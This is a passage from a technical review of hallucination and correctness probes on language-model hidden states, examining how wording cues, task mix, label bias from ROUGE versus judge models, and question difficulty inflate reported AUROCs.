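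A matching TXTEMB score also doesn't show what a probe is using, since methods with equal AUROCs can make different errors. Most methods did not benefit from the wording on HaluEval. More than half of the 22 methods scored below 0.6, including Azaria and Mitchell's probe at 0.54.

That spread is hard to reconcile with the best-known figure in *PARALLAX*, that TXTEMB explains 81% of the variance in the methods' AUROCs on the teacher-forced sets (R² = 0.81) and 8% on the live-generated ones. TXTEMB has a single value per test set, so it can only explain differences between the sets' average scores. In the main results table, those differences make up about 5% of the variance across all 22 methods on the four sets. The 0.81 therefore can't describe all 22 methods, though it may describe a selection of them.

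Hussain and Kantarcioglu got better evidence by rerunning the test with the model's own answers to the HaluEval questions, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The rerun changed the mistakes as well as the wording, and the model's own mistakes may be harder to catch than the ones ChatGPT invented. Still, the drop is large, and it is what one would expect if DRIFT had mostly learned to tell ChatGPT's sentences from the reference answers.

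### Whose answers did the probes read?

HaluBench is not live-generated, according to the paper that introduced it, but the case for the two surviving probes depends on the assumption that it is. Ravi and colleagues assembled its roughly 14,900 examples from six sources. About 10,000 come from HaluEval, and another 4,000 come from four question-answering datasets. In those 4,000, half the answers are the datasets' own and half are versions that GPT-4o rewrote to introduce an error with as few changes as possible. The last 900 come from RAGTruth. None of the twelve models in *PARALLAX* wrote any of these answers.

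HaluBench is therefore designed like the sets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu discount, and two thirds of it comes from one of them. This would explain why DRIFT, trained on HaluEval, still scored 0.725 on HaluBench. It also fits the TXTEMB score of 0.77 in their table, though TXTEMB scores only about 0.50 on the live-generated sets in a figure from the same paper.

The GPT-4o rewrites are a fairer test than the HaluEval answers, because a minimal edit leaves few traces in length or style. But a good reader can still find most of the errors in HaluBench. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge with the document, question and answer, labelled 86.5% of the examples correctly. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, so these figures don't show whether the judge or the probe is better. Still, because the judge worked only from the text, the probe's AUROC of 0.91 is not evidence that it detects a signal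 missing from the text.

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 answers that six models wrote under ordinary prompts, and had people mark every unsupported passage. The same models wrote both the right and the wrong answers, which removes the most obvious wording cue. But the six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an early Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, and again none is among the twelve in *PARALLAX*. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu fed in these answers, the probes were applied to text that other models wrote. If they generated new answers instead, the human labels would not apply to them.

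*Confidently Wrong* (2026) explains that each hidden state in this kind of model depends only on the tokens up to that point. Feeding a model its own finished answer therefore reproduces the hidden states it computed while writing it. Researchers often collect hidden states this way, and they lose no information by doing so. When the answer comes from another source, the hidden states record how the model processes that answer. They may show that the model assigned the text a low probability or that the text contradicts the document, but they cannot show how unsure the real author was.

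*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a probe that deliberately works from text alone. It is a logistic regression on the hidden states of an "observer" model that reads the document, question and answer without writing anything. One probe can therefore score answers from any model, including those behind a closed service. This is a sensible design, but it makes the probe a text-only baseline, like a judge model.

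The results in *PARALLAX* are therefore mostly about how models read answers they didn't write. Hidden states were good features for judging such answers on HaluBench, with scores near 0.91, but did not help much on RAGTruth. Neither result shows whether a model's hidden states reveal its own mistakes.

### Hiding the document from the probe

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and the model answers from them. A probe that detects unsupported answers ought to need the document. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested this by running supplied answers through a model under three conditions:

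- answer only, with neither question nor document;
- question and answer;
- question, document and answer.

A probe that compares the answer with the document should fail in the answer-only condition, where there is no document. If it succeeds, the supported and unsupported answers differ in some way unrelated to whether the document supports them.

In one test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the wrong answers after being shown the question, document and right answer. A probe given only the answer did nearly as well on this set as one given the full input. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote both the right and wrong answers, the answer-only signal was much weaker, and adding the question brought modest but consistent gains. We would expect this pattern if the probes pick up differences between authors, although the two sets also differ in subject and length.

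The most detailed result concerns PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents. Magata and Shimomura used AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged answers that are truly hallucinated over all thresholds. Unlike AUROC, its chance level is not 0.5 but the share *b* of hallucinated answers in the data. With question, document and answer, a probe on how the hidden states change scored 0.97. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above the baseline:

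(AUPRC of answer only − b) / (0.97 − b) = 0.806

If half the answers are hallucinated, the full probe scores 0.47 above chance. The answer-only probe keeps 80.6% of that margin, or 0.38, so it scores about 0.88. If only a quarter are hallucinated, the answer-only probe scores 0.83 with the same percentage.

Magata and Shimomura call the remaining gap small but not zero, which slightly understates it. In the half-and-half case, adding the question and document raises the score from 0.88 to 0.97, three quarters of the way to a perfect score. The percentage also shows only how well a probe *can* do without the document, not how much of the full probe's performance comes from the wording, because a probe that has the document may reach the same verdicts by reading it.

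In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels, and in another they replaced each answer with a hash, a meaningless string computed from it. Both controls indicate that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers and not from a leak in the software. The audit does not show that the wording cue is simple, though. The answer-only probe still reads hidden states, so it may use the model's representation of what a plausible financial answer looks like. Training an ordinary text classifier on the same answers would test whether the hidden states were needed.

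### When the type of task gives the label away

A test set can contain a shortcut even when a single model wrote every answer. RAGTruth mixes answers to questions, news summaries, and business descriptions written from structured data (JSON). Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in 69% of the business descriptions but only about 30% of the answers and summaries.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. On Llama 2 7B's answers in the test split, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712. Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.704, and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.714. The two versions of ReDeEP, then the state of the art, scored 0.733 and 0.746. ReDeEP combines how strongly the model attends to the document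 with how much the model's stored knowledge alters the output.

In the counts that Niu and colleagues published for the whole dataset, Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 888 of 1,033 business descriptions and in 944 of its 1,932 other outputs. The rule flags every business description, so it flags 48% of the hallucinated outputs (888 of 1,832) and 13% of those without hallucinations (145 of 1,133). Its AUROC on these counts is 0.68, close to the figure for the test split.

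The rule is useless within each task because it gives every output the same score. ReDeEP did not do much better within tasks, scoring 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries, and 0.395 on business descriptions, the last of which is worse than guessing. Its pooled score of 0.733 was higher than any of the three. The probes certainly had access to information about the task, because a logistic regression on the last layer identified JSON prompts perfectly. The same effect let answer length predict errors across a mixture of X-ray questions, and here reading the prompt is enough to identify the task.

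Some signal remained within each task. Dubanowska and colleagues' own logistic regressions scored 0.690 on questions, 0.656 on business descriptions and 0.638 on summaries, each at a well-chosen layer. At the layer that did best on the pooled data, the scores were 0.572, 0.556 and 0.601. These probes read the hidden states of the model that had written the answers, so they come closer than *PARALLAX* to testing whether a model's states reveal its own errors. The result is weakly positive, but it doesn't show whether a text classifier would have done as well.

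The task mix may also explain why Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes could not use this shortcut. They probably left out the business descriptions, since they describe their RAGTruth sample as news and questions, and its labels split 31% to 69%, about what those two tasks would give.

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested the detectors under distribution shift. After training or tuning on RAGTruth, five detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The logistic regression also transferred poorly between tasks within RAGTruth, scoring between 0.45 and 0.56. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but it has settings to tune. On another dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

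Dubanowska and colleagues take these failures as evidence that the detectors rely on cues specific to a task or dataset. They are probably right, given how well the task rule did, but failure to transfer is weaker evidence than the rule's success. A probe could detect real errors of one type, such as misread opening hours, and still miss errors that people made up for a reading test. A cue in the wording could also transfer well if two test sets share it, as HaluEval and HaluBench do.

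### When the label and the detector share a bias

The problems so far have come from the answers rather than the labels. Labels can also be wrong when a model writes its answers freely, because somebody has to decide which answers are right, and quick ways of deciding make mistakes. Santilli and colleagues worked out when those mistakes matter.

Let g be a detector's uncertainty score for an answer, let h be 1 if the answer is really right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ĥ be the label that the researchers assign. For a right answer *i* and a wrong answer *j*, the true AUROC is

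A = P(g_i < g_j | h_i = 1, h_j = 0)

Researchers can only compute the same quantity with ĥ in place of h. Write *u* for the share of answers labelled right that are right, and *v* for the share of answers labelled wrong that are wrong. A pair made up of one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong then falls into one of three cases:

- Both labels are correct, with probability uv. The detector ranks the pair as the labels do with probability A.
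- Both labels are mistaken, with probability (1 − u)(1 − v). The pair is really the other way round, so the detector agrees with the labels with probability 1 − A.
- Only one label is mistaken. Both answers are then really right or both really wrong, and the chance of agreement is ½.

The step from each case to its probability assumes that, among answers that are really right, the labeller's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score, and likewise among those that are wrong. Adding up the cases and simplifying gives

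measured AUROC = ½ + (u + v − 1)(A − ½)

If u and v are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to score 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to score 0.66. Such mistakes pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor. With enough data, the best detector still scores highest as long as u + v is greater than 1.

The simplification fails when the mistakes depend on the detector's score. Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of each are long. A detector that flags long answers is no better than chance, with a true AUROC of 0.5. Another detector, which flags 75 of the wrong answers and 25 of the right ones regardless of length, has a true AUROC of 0.75.

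Now suppose the labeller wrongly rejects 40 of the 50 long right answers. That leaves 60 answers labelled right, of which 10 are long, and 140 labelled wrong, of which 90 are long. The length detector flags 64% of the answers labelled wrong and 17% of those labelled right, so its measured AUROC is 0.74. The better detector flags 85 of the 140 answers labelled wrong and 15 of the 60 labelled right, so its AUROC drops to 0.68, below the length detector's. If the labeller had instead rejected 20 long and 20 short right answers, the length detector would have stayed at 0.5 and the better detector would still have scored 0.68.

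Santilli and colleagues reason that any such correlation must come from the question or the answer, since the detector doesn't normally see the label and the labeller doesn't normally see the detector's score. They demonstrate this for length, but rare words could have the same effect by making the model less certain and also lowering the overlap with the reference answer.

Many detectors depend on answer length without measuring it directly. A common uncertainty score uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, so the longer answer looks less certain even though its individual tokens are just as probable. Supervised probes can also pick up a dependence on length from their training labels. A probe trained on labels that penalise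 long answers will learn to detect length in the hidden states, and will then score better when tested against labels of the same kind. In Santilli and colleagues' comparison, how well probes performed relative to other detectors changed sharply with the choice of label.

### Relabelling with a judge model

The usual quick way to label answers is to score them with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Researchers often count an answer as right if F1 is at least 0.3.

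*The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of word-overlap scoring misjudging answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives the year 1813. The reference is "1813", so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15, and the answer counts as wrong. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". The shared word "episodes" raises F1 to 0.5, and the answer counts as right. When the reference is a single word, an answer of six words or more cannot count as right.

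The paper compared these labels with those of its judge model. On NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt, ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral 7B's answers as right and the judge marked 39.0%. ROUGE therefore rejected at least four fifths of the answers the judge accepted. The table shows how the choice of label affected AUROC on the same questions.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge |
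|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a model's own words were, on average, under its predictions. The paper's headline claim that scores drop by "up to 45.9%" comes from perplexity's fall on Mistral. That percentage is unusual because it divides the loss of 0.268 by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31%. For AUROC, what matters is the margin above chance, which fell from 0.352 to 0.084, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent skill.

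The change in the detectors' ranking matters more than the size of any one drop. Under ROUGE, length ranks first and semantic entropy last for Mistral, but semantic entropy ranks first for both models under the judge. Length's score also drops more than perplexity's, as expected if ROUGE labels mostly reflect which answers were short.

On Llama, however, perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher under the judge than under ROUGE, averaged over three question sets. Putting five example answers in the prompt also helped, probably because they taught the models to answer briefly. With the examples, ROUGE marked 20.9% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as right, and the score for answer length fell from 0.879 under ROUGE to 0.664 under the judge. Without them, it fell from 0.934 to 0.634.

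To isolate the effect of length, the researchers duplicated the sentences in Mistral's outputs without adding or removing facts, then recomputed the AUROC under ROUGE labels.

| Question set | No repeats | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The detector is probably perplexity, whose scores on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match the starting values. Repeating every answer should not improve a detector, but it did, and the formula for F1 may explain why. An answer that consists only of the reference still counts as correct after four repeats, with an F1 of 0.33. A right answer twice as long as the reference counts as correct at first, with an F1 of 0.67, but not after two repeats, when its F1 falls to 0.29. Repetition thus makes the label a stricter test of brevity,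 so detectors that track length agree with it more closely.

Judge labels match human ratings better than ROUGE labels do, but not perfectly. On 200 of Mistral's answers, agreement with human annotators was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two labels conflicted, so 0.14 probably understates ROUGE's overall agreement. Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers and also found that judge models agreed with people best.

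A judge can also share a bias with a detector. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style might affect both a judge's labels and a model's stated confidence, and that the risk is greater when the same model supplies the labels and the uncertainty score. Such a bias would be harder to find than a length bias, which can be checked by counting words.

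## How much can be predicted from the question alone?

A reader can often tell which questions are harder before seeing any answers. For example, a small language model is more likely to correctly name the first president of the United States than the chancellor of West Germany in 1970. A probe trained on right and wrong answers can score well by picking up the same signs of difficulty, in which case a reader could have made its predictions from the question alone.

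Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous people and gets 90 right, then answers 100 about obscure people and gets 30 right. A detector that flags every answer about an obscure person catches 70 of the 80 wrong answers and flags 30 of the 120 right ones, for an AUROC of 0.81. On the answers about obscure people alone, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives them all the same score.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several such hints in popular test sets. One is the form of the question. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, Llama 3 8B got 73% of the yes/no questions right and 40% of the questions with numerical answers. Another is the subject area, which sometimes matters only because the reference answers are incomplete. For example, ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, includes one about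 what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. The only accepted answer is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many questions about people's fields have this flaw, a probe can learn to predict "wrong" for all questions of that kind.

### Scoring the question by itself

Seo and colleagues measure these shortcuts with a score they call the approximate question-side effect, or AQE. They run each question through sBERT, a model with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a vector, and train a classifier on the vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC is the AQE. They assume that sBERT can represent a question's subject and type but is too small to hold many facts, and that it holds no information about which facts Llama has learned. They then train a probe on Llama's own hidden states, taken just before the answer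 begins, and credit the model with what remains:

model's contribution ≈ AUROC(probe) − AQE

They also built stricter versions of the test sets. Some drop question types that are easy to guess, such as yes/no questions, and others use different subjects for training and testing. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The Explain set consists of requests to describe a topic. The differences for the original Mintaka and HotpotQA are recalculated here because the printed ones do not match the AQE scores elsewhere in the paper.

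| Question set | Version | AQE | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | New subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | Original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka | Fewer types, new subjects | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA | Fewer types | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain | Original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
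| Explain | New subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On the original ParaRel, predicting from the question alone achieves 84% of the probe's margin above chance. The gap between the two scores is 0.062, and it shrinks to 0.029 with Llama 3 70B. The probe's score also falls from 0.888 to 0.703 when the test questions are about subjects that were not in its training data, which is good evidence that it had relied on the subject.

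The differences are harder to interpret. They grow on three of the four stricter sets, and Seo and colleagues conclude that the probe uses more information about the model once the shortcuts are gone. But Llama's hidden states also describe a question much better than sBERT's vectors do, and a better description may simply carry over better to new subjects. If so, part of the difference still comes from the question. Subtracting scores can also understate what the hidden states add, since two detectors with similar scores may catch different errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by combining the inputs. It finds that adding hidden states to log-probabilities and six question features raises AUROC by about 0.05.

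One result from Seo and colleagues suggests that the model holds useful information of its own. They told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its top candidates for the first token. This average can carry little information about a question's subject, but it scored 0.731 on ParaRel with new subjects and 0.755 on the strictest version of Mintaka, beating the hidden-state probe on both. On the original ParaRel it scored 0.692, far below the probe.

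Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, argue against the shortcut explanation. They trained question-only probes on general trivia, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted whether the models would answer correctly on other sets of knowledge questions, where they beat black-box baselines. A quirk of one dataset would not explain this result, but general difficulty could, because questions about obscure people and places are hard in every dataset.

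### Removing prompt length from a code probe

In programming tasks, the length of the description is an obvious cue of this kind, because longer descriptions often mean harder tasks. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. The model's first attempt passed on 40% of them. Before the model had written any code, a probe on the last token of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.881 in predicting which attempts would pass. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, and more flexible models of length did no better.

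To remove length from the hidden states, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of their 2,560 numbers and kept what the line did not explain:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼL)

Here hⱼ is the j-th number in the hidden state, L is the number of tokens in the prompt, and aⱼ and bⱼ come from the training tasks. A probe on the adjusted numbers scored 0.842, so it uses more than length. It may still be detecting difficulty, since two prompts of equal length can pose problems of very different difficulty. The tasks are divided into easy, medium and hard tiers, but Di Cicco did not test how well the tier alone predicts success. A programmer who read the tasks might predict success better than the tier does.

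### Asking another model to predict the errors

sBERT and a token counter are weak readers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, gave the job to other large language models. They fine-tuned each one on roughly 10,000 records of a target model's successes and failures, mostly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The predictor then gave a probability that the target would answer a new question correctly. These predictors aren't probes, but a model predicting its own success processes the question with nearly the same weights that it uses to answer. If its hidden states held a strong private signal, fine-tuning should have been able to find it.

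The table shows AUROCs for two models of similar size.

| Target model | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

With the answer included, Qwen predicts both targets better. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater subject knowledge, which helps it check answers. They removed the answer to take away that advantage, and the two models then predicted about equally well.

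Llama predicts its own success on MMLU with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicts Llama's with 78.2%. These similar figures show very little, because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly and always predicting "right" would do as well. AUROC is more informative. When the predictor doesn't see the answer, the two self-predictions average 0.755 and the two cross-predictions 0.743. For two pairs of smaller models, self-prediction leads by 0.009 and 0.005. All three gaps favour self-knowledge, but they are tiny, and choosing a stronger predictor can matter more. When Xiao and colleagues tested five smaller models without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five. It scored 0.844 on Mistral 7B's answers, while Mistral itself scored 0.633.

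Since a model's own view seemed to help so little, Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models together. They call this a generalized correctness model. It predicted Llama 3.1 8B's successes with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained on Llama's record alone. They then took away parts of the input to see which ones carried the prediction:

| Input | General predictor | Trained on Llama alone |
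|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.781 | 0.735 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.852 | 0.810 |
| Question and full response | 0.890 | 0.857 |

The question alone accounts for 72% of the general predictor's margin above chance. Adding other models' records improves the question-only score by 0.046, which suggests that many of the same questions are hard for different models. Adding the chosen letter lets the predictor compare the answer with its own knowledge. Xiao and colleagues attribute the final gain, from adding the full response, to the way the answer is phrased. However, the responses averaged 198 tokens and often included working, so the predictor may detect calculation mistakes as well as a hesitant tone.

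### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can hide private knowledge. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) after each had read a question but before it answered. Each probe predicted whether a target model would be right, using either the target's own hidden states or another model's. They call the difference the premium gap:

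premium gap = AUROC(own hidden states) − AUROC(best other model's hidden states)

On the full test sets, the gap was small for Gemma and about zero for the other two. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. If Llama's hidden states perfectly predicted whether Llama would be right, a probe using only that signal would also be correct about Gemma on about four factual questions out of five. The comparison could therefore show almost no gap even if each model's hidden states were excellent predictors of its own correctness.

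Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. They used probes trained on all the questions, because on this subset Gemma is right whenever Llama is wrong. A probe trained only on the subset could detect Llama's failures from Llama's hidden states and predict that Gemma would succeed. Llama's private signal about its own correctness would then look like information about Gemma.

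On the disagreements, a model's own hidden states won in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. The headline advantage of about 5% is easy to misread, because it is a share of the distance to a perfect score:

(own − best other) / (1 − best other)

The differences in AUROC are smaller. In a version of the test that adds a 32-billion-parameter model as a possible outside reader, they range from 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over layers, and seven of the nine are statistically significant. At the best layers they range from 0.030 to 0.081.

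The scores are also low. Dividing each difference by its percentage gives the underlying AUROCs. The probes on a model's own hidden states averaged only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on the full factual sets. Ashuach and colleagues attribute the drop to models' tendency to disagree on questions at the edge of what they know, where success is less stable. Another, simpler reason is that when exactly one of two models is right, knowing that the question is hard does not help identify which one. The test therefore removes the signal from shared difficulty, which was most of the signal for these probes.

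Ashuach and colleagues think the harder questions alone did not produce the gap, since difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally and the probes on other models' states lost more. Part of that extra loss comes from the design, though. A probe on Llama's hidden states has learned that Gemma usually succeeds when Llama does, and this rule is always wrong on questions where only one model succeeds. The gap therefore adds the help from Gemma's private signal to the harm from Llama's. It is still decent evidence that such signals exist, because without them there would be neither help nor harm, but it overstates what a user would gain from a model's own hidden states. The full test sets are a better guide to that gain, which on factual sets was at most about 0.02 averaged over layers and 0.03 at the best layers.

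In mathematics, a model's own hidden states had no advantage even on the disagreements. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, other models' states were usually better predictors. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a problem determines how hard it is, so any capable model can judge it. Timing may also matter, because the models wrote up to 2,048 tokens of working after the probe took its reading, and a slip in the working may not be predictable that early. A short factual answer depends more on whether the model can recall a fact. On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own states was near zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onward.

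Another of their tests measured how much the names in a question contribute to the prediction. They replaced each question with "This text discusses" followed by a list of its names and nouns, then trained probes on the model's hidden states for that sentence. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original margin above chance on the factual sets but fell to chance on GSM1K. A well-known name is thus a strong hint that the answer will be right, although the test can't separate a name's general fame from the model's familiarity with it.

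### Refusing an answer or making one up

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) separates predicting whether a model will be right from predicting whether a model that lacks the answer will refuse or invent one. Other studies often combine the two. The test set, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62%, 33% and 19.5% of the questions in these groups, respectively.

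Kazei compared a probe on the last token of the question with four text-only baselines. One used the question's words, and the other three used features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned, with or without its subject and a human label for its expected difficulty. The table gives plain accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B and shows the best of the four baselines in each row.

| Prediction | Questions | Best baseline | Probe | Gain in points |
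|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or not | All | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Right or not | Before the cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Right or not | Obscure | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | All | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | After the cutoff | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

The small gains for correctness are within the variation between test folds, but the gains aren't small for every model. On samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, two other sets of factual questions, the probe beat the best baseline by 25 and 21 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. The probe's lead on PopQA was also only 6 points for a larger Qwen model, so model size is unlikely to explain the difference. Kazei points to a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have required a clearer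 internal signal. Most of Llama's gain remained when Kazei left out the refusals.

But those baselines were weak. A word counter trained on a few hundred questions has little chance to learn which people are famous, while a language model already has that information. When Ashuach and colleagues compared a larger Llama's hidden states with a baseline of other language models, the hidden states had almost no advantage on the full test sets. The two studies used different models and measures, but the contrast suggests that a good part of the 21 to 25 points could come from a better reading of the question.

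Kazei argues that the gain is larger on refusals because refusing is the model's own decision. The late hidden states produce that decision, so they must contain it. Whether an answer is right also depends on the world, and the model does not have to represent the answer's correctness anywhere.

The refusal probe seems to have been largely predicting the first word of the answer. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and when Kazei converted the probe's direction into scores for each token, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 invented answers, every refusal opened with a typical refusal word, and so did 10% of the invented answers. Checking that one word would give a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on this sample, compared with the probe's 0.87 on the larger set. The probe is useful to someone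 who needs a prediction before the model starts to write, but checking the first word once it appears probably works at least as well.

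## Do hidden states predict correctness better than the answer itself?

A direct test gives the model's finished answer to both the probe and a detector that reads only the text. Few studies do this. Most compare the probe with the model's output probabilities instead, so they don't show what a good reader would have caught from the text.

### Free answers and fragments

Villuri and colleagues tested this directly on a logic task. They asked small models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises, then trained probes on the writing model's hidden states to predict which conclusions were right. Their text-only baseline used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete. They labelled the answers first with a quick keyword match and then with two strong language models as judges. The two judges agreed on at least 99% of answers.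 The table gives AUROCs on data unlike the training data.

| Labels | Ten surface features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword match | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judges, strict standard (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judges, lenient standard (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Adding the hidden states to the ten features did not improve predictions of correctness. This is because these models fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, and a short script can detect the fragments.

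The hidden states at the end of an answer very likely encode whether the answer is complete. The probe probably scored lower than the baseline because it had to find that fact among thousands of numbers, while the baseline received it directly. The result therefore shows that the probe was unnecessary for this task, but it doesn't show that the hidden states lacked the information. The result may also be specific to weak models, since counting fragments can't help when a model always writes complete, fluent sentences.

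The labels mattered as much as the baseline. Under the judges' strict standard, the share of right answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. Keyword matching favours detectors that pick up an answer's form, much as word-overlap labels favoured length on factual questions. Villuri and colleagues found that this false signal carried over to new data.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that free generation cannot show whether a model's hidden states contain more information about correctness than its written answer, because the written answer already explains the probe's success. They therefore designed a second task in which the written answer gives no information about correctness.

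### A model that always says yes

The second task is the logic test from the discussion of added value. The model answers YES or NO to whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and exactly half of the 1,200 conclusions do. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%, and a detector using only its answers would have an AUROC of 0.5. A probe on its hidden states reached 0.964.

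It would be natural to say that the model knew the right verdict and hid it. But between the hidden states and the printed word lies the logit margin:

m = (w_YES − w_NO) · h

Here h is the final hidden state, and w_YES and w_NO are the rows of the output matrix that produce the logits for the two words. If the model must choose between the two, it answers YES whenever m is above zero. The margin requires no training, and anyone who can read the model's log-probabilities can compute it. On the same 1,200 trials, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887.

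Those two facts can both be true because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.1 and 3.2, and two invalid ones have 2.6 and 1.9. The ranking is perfect, but all four margins are above zero, so the model says YES to all of them. A threshold of 2.9 would classify all four correctly. Qwen3-0.6B's actual margins for valid and invalid conclusions did overlap, but again none was negative, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

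Villuri and colleagues repaired the model by changing only the threshold. They tested each threshold only on a logical structure they had not used to fit it. The fitted value was about 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and it requires no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The mean margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to 81.4%, while the margin's AUROC barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893). The examples seem to have corrected the threshold without teaching the model much logic.

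The wording of the prompt also moves the threshold. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, and accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved further from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). A threshold fitted for one phrasing worked less well for another, so a user would have to refit it for each prompt. Refitting cannot fix every failure. When the answers were arbitrary letters, with "B" meaning that the conclusion was supported, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one option order, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards.

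### How much of the verdict reaches the output

From these measurements Villuri and colleagues derive a diagnosis for models whose answers carry no information:

- **Miscalibrated:** the margin ranks the cases well but lies on one side of the threshold. One number repairs the model.
- **Concealed:** a probe scores well and the margin is near 0.5. Only someone with the hidden states can recover the verdict.
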